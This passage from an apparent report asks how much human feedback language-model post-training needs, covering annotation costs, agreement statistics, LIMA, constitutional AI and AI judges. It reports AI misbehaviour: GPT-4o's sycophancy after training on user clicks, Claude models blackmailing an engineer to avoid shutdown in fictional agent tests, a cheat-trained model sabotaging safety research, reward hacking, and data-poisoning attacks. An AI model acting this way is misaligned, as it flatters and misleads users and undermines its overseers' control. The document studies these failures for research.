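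For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues used more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions. Annotators needed a relevant degree to judge science questions and experience as software engineers to judge code. Three to five people independently judged each pair of responses and wrote a sentence or two to justify their choice, without help from language models. The 40,476 published comparisons therefore required at least 121,000 judgements.

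The average conversation in that dataset has 2,638 characters, and each of the two responses averages 1,695. Together they come to about 1,100 words, which take nearly five minutes to read at a normal speed of 240 words a minute. For 23.4 million comparisons, reading alone would take 1.8 million hours with one annotator per pair and 5.5 million with three. At $100 an hour, near the top of what specialists earn for this work, three annotators per pair would cost about $550 million, compared with about $30 million at the crowdworker price.

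Models also write much more than they used to. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord reports that DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 used 12,000 to 23,000 tokens on each problem from a mathematics competition, and guesses that a model working on a long software task might write a million. A person would need about 52 hours to read that much. In practice, annotators would look at the finished program and skip most of the work that led to it, so they would miss any misbehaviour that left no trace in the result.

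Labels also go out of date. As Llama 2 improved, its responses changed, and a reward model can quickly lose accuracy on responses unlike the ones it learned from. Touvron and colleagues therefore collected new comparisons every week, using the latest versions of the model, and trained five successive versions with RLHF. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds, each with new annotations, and the team made the prompts harder as the model improved. Old labels keep some value, since Meta trained each Llama 3 reward model on all its preference data. But it used only the latest batches for direct preference optimisation.

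Responses from better models are also harder to compare. Llama 2's helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators 80.7 per cent of the time when they had called one response significantly better. It agreed only 54.7 per cent of the time, barely above chance, when they had called the difference negligible or were unsure. Annotators agreed with each other less on similar responses, too. As more of a model's responses become good, more of the comparisons are close, and each label gives the reward model less information.

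### How often annotators agree

InstructGPT's training labellers agreed about 73 per cent of the time, and the separate group that Ouyang and colleagues hired did so 77 per cent of the time. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63 per cent of the time. These percentages look better than they are, because two people who choose at random between two responses agree half the time. A common correction is Cohen's kappa:

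κ = (p − p₀) / (1 − p₀)

Here p is the observed rate of agreement and p₀ is the rate expected by chance. The formula gives 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the chance rate. If p₀ is one half, 73 per cent agreement gives 0.46 and 63 per cent gives 0.26.

Careful annotators disagree as well. For *Human or Synthetic?*, two of the researchers each judged the same 50 pairs of general responses and 50 pairs of summaries, following the same instructions. They agreed on 80 per cent of the general responses (κ = 0.58) but only 60 per cent of the summaries (κ = 0.21). The samples are small, but both researchers knew exactly what the project was trying to measure. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that annotators' preferences diverged on about 39 per cent of the pairs in a larger dataset called MultiPref. Agreement was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2 on a version of kappa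 that penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

HelpSteer3-Preference scores 0.89 on the same kind of measure, which seems to contradict all this. Stricter recruitment probably raised the score, but so did filtering. From the three to five judgements of each pair, Wang and colleagues kept the three that agreed most closely, and they dropped the pair if even those were far apart. *HelpSteer2* had used a similar procedure after finding low agreement in its initial annotations. Some of the discarded judgements were surely careless, but others may have come from people who wanted something different from the response, and the filtered data doesn't show a reward model what those people preferred.

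### What laboratories spend on human data

Developers are spending heavily on specialists. Mercor, a San Francisco company, recruits doctors, lawyers, programmers and other professionals to train and evaluate models for customers including OpenAI and Anthropic. In February 2026 it had more than 30,000 contractors, paid them over $1.5 million a day in total and offered up to $100 an hour, according to a Business Insider report relayed in Minfin's *Стартап Mercor платить понад $1 млн на день експертам у різних галузях* (2026). Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, up 70 per cent from a year earlier, and about 91 per cent of it came from companies that build foundation models, according to a financial document seen by the news site The Information and summarised in 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (2026). Contractors receive about two thirds of the revenue, so their pay had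 risen to roughly $2.3 million a day.

Investors expect demand for AI training data to last. Mercor raised $750 million in November 2026 at a $20 billion valuation, according to PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026). The company also wants Chinese model developers as customers and plans to open an office in Asia, The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports.

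This is some evidence that human judgement is scarce, since companies with the best models still pay people to assess them. It is also evidence that the supply grows when there is money for it. Mercor's 30,000 contractors could do the 5.5 million hours of reading calculated above in about 180 hours each, or less than five weeks of full-time work. People qualified to judge the hardest tasks are more difficult to find, because hourly pay can't quickly increase the number of experts in a narrow field.

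Spending on human feedback is still small compared with spending on computing. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* says that OpenAI forecast spending $500 million on acquiring training data that year and expected that cost to fall. Even if all of that went to people who judge responses, it would be less than 2 per cent of the $32 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on training in 2026. Mercor's revenue growth of 70 per cent a year is also slower than the 3.1-fold annual rise in tokens per active parameter between 2022 and 2025. However, one company's revenue is a poor measure of human feedback. Mercor also sells evaluations, and in July 2026 it announced it was buying Deeptune, which designs simulated software environments where models can practise tasks with less human feedback.

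### Feedback from users

Users provide far more judgements than any company could buy. Between April 2023 and January 2024, more than 90,000 volunteers cast about 240,000 votes on a public website for comparing models, according to *Chatbot Arena* (2024). A commercial chatbot can collect many more. At ChatGPT's 2025 rate of 3 billion messages a day, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on one reply in a thousand would give OpenAI 3 million labels a day, or 23.4 million in about eight days.

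In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. User feedback sometimes favours agreeable responses, and OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

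Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's automatic evaluations, none of which measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the evaluation and user test results and released it. The rollout finished on 25 April, and by 28 April the company had begun to restore the previous version. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

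More clicks would not have helped, because they measure whether a user liked a reply at the time. Suppose the average click overrates flattery by an amount b, and individual clicks vary around that average with variance σ². An estimate based on n independent clicks then has an expected squared error of

b² + σ²/n

The second term shrinks towards zero as clicks accumulate, but b² stays the same. A few careful testers can therefore be more useful than millions of users if their judgements are less biased.

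OpenAI changed several things at once, so the episode cannot isolate the effect of any one change, and the company called its explanation an early assessment. OpenAI also found that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases. Still, the episode makes it hard to argue that a laboratory with hundreds of millions of users has all the human feedback it needs.

### How much information a label carries

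A choice between two responses carries at most one bit of information, the amount in the result of a fair coin toss. Asking for more detail raises the limit. Llama 2's annotators also rated, on a four-point scale, how strongly they preferred their choice, which gives eight possible answers and a maximum of three bits.

Disagreement lowers the amount that gets through. Suppose every pair has a right answer and each labeller gives it with probability q, independently of the others. Two labellers then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², so 73 per cent agreement implies that q is about 0.84. The information in one label is at most

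1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

which comes to 0.36 bits. For the 63 per cent agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers, q is about 0.75 and the information is 0.20 bits. The calculation treats every pair as equally difficult and every disagreement as a mistake, so it is only a rough guide.

Pretraining supplies much more information than human feedback. With a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 tokens, each token carries at most about 16 bits. Ord notes that this falls to about 11 bits for a model that has learned only how common each token is, and estimates about 3 bits for most of pretraining, when the model can already predict much of the text. At 3 bits per token, Llama 2's 2 trillion tokens would hold about 6 trillion bits. Its 1.4 million human comparisons hold at most 1.4 million bits if they record only which response won. The ratio is then about 4 million to one,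 or about 12 million to one if the comparisons are as noisy as those of InstructGPT's labellers.

Ord writes about reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check. A model may write 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it learns whether its answer was right, so it gains less than 0.0001 bits of information per token. On software tasks that take a million tokens, it gains less than a millionth of a bit per token. Human comparisons of long responses have the same problem, because the annotator gives only one verdict at the end.

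Using a reward model to score millions of new responses doesn't raise this limit. Its scores come from the labels and pretraining, so they add no new information about what people want. Ord warns against reading too much into the ratios, because they measure the most a model could learn, which may be far more than it does learn, and because some bits are much more useful than others. Knowing whether a task succeeded is nearly always useful, while the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board is almost useless. A comparison between a helpful and a harmful response may be more useful for alignment than thousands of pages of web text, but counting bits doesn't measure that difference.

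In *The Alignment Bottleneck*, Cao (2025) tries to turn the information argument into a theorem. In Cao's model, a person first forms a judgement, which compresses their values, and then expresses it as a label. Each stage can carry a limited amount of information, and the smaller limit is the total capacity, C.

Imagine M possible sets of values, all equally likely, that call for clearly different behaviour. Acting on the right set costs at most ε, and acting on a wrong one costs at least ε + Δ, on a scale from 0 to 1. A standard result called Fano's inequality gives the smallest possible chance of picking the wrong set when information is limited. Multiplying that chance by the cost of a mistake gives Cao's main bound on the average loss R:

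R ≥ (ε + Δ) × (1 − (C + log 2) / log M)

If the right side is negative, the bound is zero. In bits, log 2 is 1, and with 1,024 sets of values, log M is 10. If a label carries 4 bits about them and any mistake gives a loss of 1, the loss is at least 1 − (4 + 1)/10, or one half. With about a million sets, log M is 20 and the loss is at least three quarters. Under further assumptions, Cao also gives an upper bound that depends on the same capacity.

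The number of labels does not appear in the lower bound, and Cao concludes that collecting more of them can't push the loss below it. This conclusion depends on the model's assumptions that each case has its own values, drawn independently of the others, and that the system acts on a single piece of feedback about each case. If many labels concern the same stable values, as developers hope, their information can add up. Ten people who each supply 1 bit about one question can supply up to 10 bits between them. The theorem better describes bias or confusion that all annotators share, which repetition doesn't remove. Nobody has measured C for real annotators, and Cao lists this as a priority for future work.

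### The missing premise

Even if all these points are right, they do not show that a model trained on thirty times as much text per parameter needs more human feedback. That would follow only if the number of labels required grew with the amount of training text, or with tokens per parameter. The counts cover only what developers collected, and Llama 2's developers did not choose 1.4 million comparisons because the model was trained on 2 trillion tokens. Touvron and colleagues did find that their reward model was still improving as labels accumulated, but the pretraining data was held fixed.

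The answer also depends greatly on which premise is chosen. The table scales up the 1.4 million comparisons used for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 to the two DeepSeek-V4 models.

| If the labels needed grow with | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| total training tokens | 23 million | 23 million |
| tokens per active parameter | 33 million | 122 million |
| tokens per total parameter | 1 million | 5.6 million |

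V4-Pro needs fewer labels than Llama 2 by one measure, and the smaller V4-Flash needs almost four times as many as V4-Pro by another. Like the Qwen3 models, the Llama 2 family gives reason to doubt that the need for labels follows tokens per parameter. The 7-billion-parameter version had ten times as many tokens per parameter as the largest one, but Meta did not collect ten times as many comparisons for it. Instead, Meta fine-tuned the small model on responses from the large one that the reward model had scored highly.

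Total tokens are a more plausible cause, since a model trained on more text can do more things that people might want to check. But token count is a poor measure of what a model can do. Repeating old text also raises the count, and it is hard to see why that would require more human comparisons.

The need for labels might instead grow with the variety of people a model serves. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025) claim in *The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment* that representing the whole world's values would take 10 million to 100 million samples, and that current practice uses 1,000 to 10,000. Their figure for current practice is far too low, since Meta had collected 1.4 million comparisons two years earlier. The 23 million calculated from DeepSeek-V4's training text falls within the range they say is needed, but their argument is about differences between people and would apply equally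 to a model trained on a tenth as much text.

To complete the argument, researchers would have to show that longer pretraining itself makes a model harder to align. The main theoretical attempt is the elasticity theorem, which concerns how easily a model reverts to what it learned in pretraining. An experiment would compare copies of one model trained on different amounts of similar text, and count how many labels each needed to reach the same standard of behaviour.

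## The view that a small amount of human feedback is enough

On this view, pretraining supplies a model's abilities, and post-training only selects which of them the model uses. A pretrained model can continue a physics lecture, a sales pitch or an insult because it has read plenty of each. Human feedback shows it which kind of text to produce when someone asks a question. The amount of feedback needed therefore depends on how much behaviour the developer has to specify, and a model that has read thirty times as much text would need no more labels. InstructGPT is consistent with this view, since it could follow some instructions in French after fine-tuning that was almost all in English.

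### The LIMA experiment

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA*. Under this hypothesis, a model learns almost all of its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and alignment teaches it which formats to use with people. If this is true, a fairly small set of examples should be enough to align it.

To test this, they took the largest first-generation Llama, which had 65 billion parameters and had been trained on about 1.4 trillion tokens, and fine-tuned it on 1,000 prompts with good responses, about 750,000 tokens in all. The set contained 400 answers from the Stack Exchange forums, 200 wikiHow articles, 150 pieces of creative writing from Reddit and 50 items from an existing collection of language tasks. The researchers wrote the other 200 responses themselves. They made the prompts as varied as possible but kept all the responses in the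 style of a helpful assistant. They used only supervised fine-tuning, without preference labels or reinforcement learning.

Crowdworkers then compared the resulting model, also called LIMA, with other models on 300 new prompts. They preferred LIMA's response or called a tie 43 per cent of the time against GPT-4, 46 per cent against Anthropic's Claude, 58 per cent against Google's Bard and 65 per cent against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. LIMA also did better than the same Llama model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. In an experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, more varied prompts and better responses improved the results, but up to 16 times as many examples from the same forums did not.

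These results are now mainly of historical interest. LIMA was compared with models from April 2023, and even then crowdworkers preferred GPT-4 in 57 per cent of cases. LIMA was weak at conversation. It failed to follow the request within three exchanges in 6 out of 10 test conversations, though adding 30 example dialogues cut its failures from 15 in 42 replies to 1 in 46. Only 13 of the training examples concerned safety. LIMA responded safely to 80 per cent of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It recommended a medicine to a user who wanted to secretly drug a neighbour's barking dog. Zhou and colleagues acknowledged that LIMA was less robust than commercial products and that writing such training examples takes a lot of effort.

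### How small is a small amount?

LIMA's count of a thousand examples understates the human contribution, and it measures something different from the 1.4 million comparisons collected for Llama 2. Zhou and colleagues accepted a Stack Exchange answer only if it had a score of at least 10, so the 400 answers they chose had received at least 4,000 upvotes from forum users. Written responses also carry more information than choices. At Ord's estimate of 3 bits per token, the 685,000 tokens of LIMA's responses hold about 2 million bits, more than all the choices in Llama 2's comparisons, although most of LIMA's bits concern details of wording that hardly matter.

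Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, tried to measure the amount directly. They define the complexity of a task T, for someone who already has a model with parameters θ, as the length of the shortest program that uses the model to reach a score of at least δ:

C(T at δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P with θ) ≥ δ }

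The program might contain a prompt, some compressed training examples or a small set of changes to the model's parameters. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that a pretrained model lets a short program do many tasks that would otherwise need a very long one. The three pretrained models in the study solved between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent of a set of grade-school maths problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about the length of a paragraph, raised the score of the largest model, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo3, to 72.2 per cent. A program of about 150 kilobytes raised it to 78.4 per cent, and much longer programs barely improved on that.

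That is strong evidence that the ability was already in the model. It is weaker evidence that people need to supply little feedback, because the researchers counted only the finished program and not the data they used to find it. Preference labels are also a slow way to send information. At 0.36 bits each, the estimate for InstructGPT's labels, it would take about 12,000 comparisons to convey 4,358 bits and over 3 million to convey 150 kilobytes. (A shorter program may exist that nobody has found, so these figures could be too high.)

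### Reasoning

The hypothesis has had most trouble with reasoning. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned several Llama and Mistral models on growing numbers of examples. The models learned the right format from about 100, but their reasoning kept improving as far as the data went, which for maths was 7,500 examples. Accuracy P rose with the number of examples D roughly as

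P ∝ D^(1/b)

where b is a constant for each model and task. Every doubling of the data therefore multiplies accuracy by the same factor, although this has to stop before accuracy reaches 100 per cent.

They also compared two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, one fine-tuned on LIMA's 1,000 examples and the other on 1,000 maths problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7 per cent of the test problems and the maths copy 46.5 per cent. Yet when GPT-4o judged the responses using LIMA's judging instructions, it preferred the LIMA copy 84.4 per cent of the time and the maths copy 0.24 per cent. The judge favoured the more accurate model on questions that required linking several facts. But the maths result casts doubt on the original evidence for the hypothesis, which came from asking people and GPT-4 which response they preferred.

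Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the hypothesis can hold without guaranteeing the best possible score, because a model may need little information to do a task well and much more to do it as well as it can. This is a fair defence, but it means dropping the claim that matters most to a developer who wants the best model, which is that a few examples are enough.

In 2025 a dataset called LIMO revived the idea for competition mathematics. According to the survey *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), its makers sampled solutions to 2,125 problems from three strong reasoning models, ranked the best ones and fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on the top 800. It did well, but larger datasets have since done better on a smaller model. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on up to 1.2 million examples and beat both LIMO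 and another set of about 1,000. Over four versions of their data, scores on a 2025 mathematics competition rose as follows:

| Training examples | Competition score |
|---|---|
| 17,000 | 12.7% |
| 114,000 | 25.3% |
| 1 million | 38.7% |
| 1.2 million | 53.3% |

The last jump came mostly from better data, since the amount hardly changed. According to the survey, the smallest datasets work best on larger models, so model size may explain part of the disagreement. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat, 2025) shows mathematically that a small selected set can do better or worse than the full data, depending on how much data there is and how good it is.

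Small datasets may also leave weaknesses that ordinary tests miss. In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025), the LIMO model solved problems decently on its own but was the worst model tested at recovering when its reasoning was disrupted. In follow-up experiments, models trained on less data were not always worse at recovering, but their results varied greatly from one saved version to the next.

*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) states the strongest form of the hypothesis, that no amount of post-training can bring out a capability the model never acquired in pretraining. This is hard to test because one can always argue that a seemingly new ability already existed in a weak form. *Represented but misread* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis holds for how a model represents the text it reads but not for the model as a whole, because in some models post-training reduced the information available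 at the point where the model gives its answer.

The dispute over reasoning matters less for human feedback than it seems, because models wrote the solutions in both LIMO and the OpenThoughts data. Going from 800 examples to 1.2 million therefore took a lot of computing but little human judgement.

### Long agent tasks

Researchers have had the same debate about agents, which use tools to carry out multi-step tasks. *LIMI* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on 78 demonstrations of software and research work. The model scored 73.5 per cent on the AgencyBench test, against 45.1 per cent for GLM-4.5, and did better than models trained on 10,000 samples. However, each demonstration records a whole collaboration between a person and a model, and their average length is 42,400 tokens. Together they contain about 3.3 million tokens, over four times as many as LIMA's 1,000 examples.

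Later work supports the idea that choosing data well can matter more than collecting a lot of it. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a model that beat another built on the same base by 3 per cent, though it was trained on less than a tenth as many recorded attempts at tasks. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026), a model trained on all the short attempts and a well-chosen half of the long ones was more reliable than one trained on everything. But someone first has to produce the attempts to choose from. *Tev* (2026) attributes the poor performance of open models on long tasks largely to a lack of training data and of a working recipe. To address this, it introduces 1,170 practice environments that measure progress automatically.

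All four studies mainly measured whether agents completed their tasks, but an agent can complete a task and still do something along the way that its user would not have allowed.

### Safety

Anthropic found that safety training for chat did not fully carry over to agents. Nearly all the data on harmless behaviour used to train its Claude 4 models consisted of chats without tools. In fictional tests where the models acted as agents, they sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) conclude that this gap in training was the main cause, because the models fell back on what they had learned in pretraining. That fits the idea that post-training selects among behaviours the model already has. It also shows the danger of relying on that selection in settings the training did not cover.

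They then tried several datasets on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it misbehaved in three such tests:

| Added training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Situations like the tests, with safe responses | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar situations, with responses that discuss the ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
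| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data worked as well as 28 times as much data that resembled the tests, and it also gave the best results on a broader assessment. Most of the difference came from the quality of the data. Claude wrote the responses, then revised them against Anthropic's document on how the model should behave. Without that revision, the rate was 19 per cent. The data needed few human labels because human judgement entered mainly through the document. Kutasov and colleagues caution that they can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations they did not test, and that the methods may work less well on more capable models.

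Anthropic's *The persona selection model* offers one explanation for such broad effects. During pretraining a model learns to imitate many kinds of character, and post-training refines one of them, the assistant. A few examples can then change much of the model's behavior, because the model infers what sort of character would behave that way. The change can be for better or worse. When Anthropic trained Claude to cheat on coding tasks, the model also sabotaged safety research and expressed a desire for world domination. Anthropic is unsure how well the theory will hold as developers make post-training longer and more intensive.

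The same few examples can also fit several different sets of values. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) report that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which description of their intended behaviour they had been trained on beforehand.

Values taught with a small dataset may not last. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) used about 3,000 synthetic documents to teach an 8-billion-parameter model compassion for animals. It scored 77 per cent on their 26-question test, against 40 per cent for a model trained on questions and answers. The advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction training.

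### Training-set size in automated alignment research

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) ran a much larger set of experiments in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents look for ways to correct ten known failures, including sycophancy, deception and social bias. Each agent proposed a method, assembled the training data and trained a small open model for about 30 minutes. Software then scored the model on three to five benchmarks, and the agent repeated this process for up to 48 hours.

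The agents proposed 1,601 methods, and the researchers could recover the training set size for 1,449 of them. For each failure, they sorted the methods into ten groups from the lowest scores to the highest and compared the groups' average training set sizes. Methods with larger training sets did not generally score better. For seven of the ten failures, the rank correlation between size and score was between −0.12 and +0.11, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the two rankings match exactly.

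The other three failures had positive correlations:

- **Power seeking** had a correlation of 0.64, and the average set grew from 286 examples in the lowest group to 530 in the highest.
- **Hallucination** had a correlation of 0.66, but the sets grew only from 2,730 examples to 2,845.
- **Reward hacking**, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its success is measured, had a correlation of 0.44, based on just 34 methods.

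Chen and colleagues stress that this result is observational. The better methods also differed in their training objectives, data filtering and settings, so more data might still have improved any one of them. The range of dataset sizes was also narrow, because agents working on the same failure tended to use similar amounts of data and the 30-minute limit probably discouraged very large sets. The analysis therefore can't show what a hundred times as much data would do.

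In a separate trial, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. With about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65 per cent on an automated audit of the ten failures, close to the released model's 72 per cent. Llama 2's developers used almost 600 times as many comparisons. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and the agent tested over 50 solutions on the same audit, so the best score may be partly luck.

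The small datasets also depended on human work that isn't included in the example counts. Before an agent could correct a failure, people had to notice it, define it and find a way to measure it. Chen and colleagues point out that rare or unknown failures have no benchmarks for an agent to improve on.

### What a few examples leave out

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that the number of examples needed to teach a model a narrow behaviour stays roughly constant across model sizes. This agrees with the view that bigger training runs need no more feedback than smaller ones, but it is weak evidence about values. A narrow behaviour is one response to one cue, so every example teaches the same thing and a simple test shows whether the model has learned it. Honesty has to hold across very different situations, including some where a lie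 would please the user or help finish the task.

Rare situations are easy to miss with a small sample. Suppose that one message in 10,000 raises a particular problem. The chance that a random sample of n messages includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^n

which is under 10 per cent for 1,000 messages and reaches 95 per cent only at about 30,000. A service with 3 billion messages a day would meet the problem 300,000 times a day. Developers can choose their examples instead of sampling at random, which takes far fewer, but only if someone has thought of the problem. Otherwise they have to hope that the model generalises, as Claude did from the advice data.

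When people disagree about values, the difficulty is finding out what they want. A developer needs to ask about 384 people in a group to estimate what share of it prefers one answer to another, within 5 percentage points and with 95 per cent confidence. Covering 100 disputed questions and 20 groups would take 768,000 judgements, over half as many as Meta collected for Llama 2. LIMA's researchers could write examples in a consistent style themselves, but they could not have answered these questions on everyone's behalf. The total depends on how many questions and groups the developer wants to cover, not on the amount of training data. The view may therefore be right that feedback need not grow with training data, but a thousand examples can still be too few.

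When raters can't judge the work, they may all err in the same direction. Collecting more labels won't remove that bias, just as more clicks from users wouldn't have stopped ChatGPT's flattery. GPT-4o's preference for polished but wrong maths answers was easy to detect because the right answers were known. A long proof or a security design may have no known answer to check against, so developers need a more reliable way to check the work.

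## The view that AI judges and automatic checks can supply the rest

A computer can run a program's tests in seconds, and a language model can compare two essays almost as fast. On this view, such checks can do most of the judging in post-training, and developers can add more of them as computing power grows. People still decide what counts as a good response, but they write it down as principles, scoring criteria or tests that software applies millions of times.

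### Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, replaced human labels for harmful behaviour with 16 written principles. One was to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The researchers started with a model that had been trained with human feedback to be helpful but not to avoid harm. They gave it prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour, then had it criticise its own answer against a randomly chosen principle and rewrite it. When a user wanted to get into a neighbour's wifi, for example, the model first recommended an app, then noted that this would invade the neighbour's privacy, and finally advised against it. The researchers collected four revisions for each prompt and fine-tuned a pretrained model on them.

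The second stage used AI feedback. The fine-tuned model wrote two responses to each prompt. Another model, the judge, was given both responses and one of the principles, and picked the less harmful response in a multiple-choice format. The judge's probabilities for the two options became the label, so a label could record a 60 per cent preference as well as a strong one. Training then followed the usual RLHF steps.

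AI labels replaced human ones for only half of the task. Models supplied all 182,831 comparisons of harmlessness, but people supplied 135,296 comparisons of helpfulness and wrote 42,496 of the provocative prompts. Crowdworkers rated the resulting model as less harmful than one trained on human labels for both qualities. This test probably favours the AI labels, because the researchers told these crowdworkers to prefer answers that explain an objection over evasive ones, while the older human labels had tended to reward evasion. With too much training, the model could become overly harsh or add stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to provocative prompts.

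Anthropic has since moved from short principles to long explanations. The constitution it published in January 2026 gives reasons for the behaviour it describes, in the hope that Claude will apply them to situations no rule covers. Claude uses the document to write training conversations and rank possible responses, which Anthropic can use to train later versions. The software developer Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, puts its length at over 35,000 tokens. At Ord's estimate of 3 bits per token, that is about 105,000 bits, as much information as 290,000 comparisons with labels as noisy as InstructGPT's. Many of those bits concern phrasing, but people can read and criticise a document more easily than hundreds of thousands of choices.

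### AI labels compared with human labels

An AI judge can also label comparisons without a constitution. People then supply the prompts, the judge's instructions and usually some labels of their own to check its labels against.

The main direct test of this method is from 2023. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, took existing sets of human comparisons and had a large Google model, PaLM 2 Large, label the pairs afresh. They showed it each pair twice, in both orders, and averaged the results, because models tend to favour a response for its position. They then trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, and used each to train a small language model. People judged the results without knowing any of the old labels:

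| Task and measure | AI labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: preferred to the starting model | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful dialogue: preferred to the starting model | 63% | 64% |
| Harmless dialogue: rated harmless | 88% | 76% |

In direct comparisons, people liked models trained on AI labels about as much as models trained on human labels, preferring them 50 per cent of the time for summaries and 52 per cent for helpful dialogue. Lee and colleagues estimated that the AI labels cost less than a tenth as much. Summaries improved even when the AI judge was no larger than the model being trained. Combining human and AI labels did no better than using human labels alone.

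This is good evidence that AI labels can replace crowdworkers' labels on tasks that most readers can judge. But crowdworkers' labels are a fairly low standard. The human labels for dialogue came from Anthropic's 2022 dataset, whose crowdworkers had often disagreed with the company's own researchers.

*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes human feedback as "high-noise, low-bias" and AI feedback as low-noise and high-bias. AI labels, like clicks from ChatGPT's users, are cheap enough to collect in large numbers, which averages out the noise but doesn't remove the bias.

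Developers can use a small number of human labels to measure that bias. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes research on combining plentiful AI labels with a limited human set. A simple case shows what this can save. Suppose a developer wants to estimate how often people prefer one style of answer to another. People and the judge each choose either style half the time, and they agree on a fraction a of the pairs. If AI labels cost nothing, the human labels only have to correct the judge, and the number needed for a given precision falls to

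1 − (2a − 1)²

of what it would be without the judge. At 90 per cent agreement that is 36 per cent, and at 77 per cent agreement it is 71 per cent. A very good judge therefore saves almost two thirds of the human labels, and a mediocre one less than a third.

Agreement of 77 per cent between AI judges and humans is realistic for some tasks. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) used AI judges to compare corrections of ungrammatical text. When three AI votes were unanimous, they matched the human consensus in 77.4 per cent of cases, compared with 57.9 per cent when the votes were split. The test covered only 100 pairs. Unanimity helps to pick out better labels, but almost a quarter of the unanimous ones still differed from the human consensus.

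### Scoring against written criteria

A comparison gives one verdict on a whole response. A rubric divides the verdict into criteria that a response either meets or fails, and a judge marks each one separately. The usual formula, as in *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026), is

r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here c is 1 if the response meets a criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and w is that criterion's weight. Suppose a medical question has one critical criterion with a weight of 5, one major criterion weighted 3 and one minor criterion weighted 1. A response that misses only the major criterion scores 6/9, or 0.67.

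In the simplest arrangement, experts write the criteria and a model does the scoring, which costs very little. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a model on about 320 prompts with an average of 7.4 expert-curated criteria each, and the scoring cost about $12 in total. On 81 other prompts, the number of responses that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30, although the researchers had also used those prompts to choose the best version of the model.

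Writing the criteria is the expensive part, and large collections can require hundreds of doctors or bankers. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, tested whether models could write their own. They gathered 1,147 pairs of responses, choosing many in which the worse response looked better because it was much longer or more neatly formatted. Annotators wrote criteria for each prompt, usually four to six, without seeing the responses. AI judges then chose between the responses with no rubric, with a rubric they had written themselves and with the human one. Four of the seven judges scored as follows:

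| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

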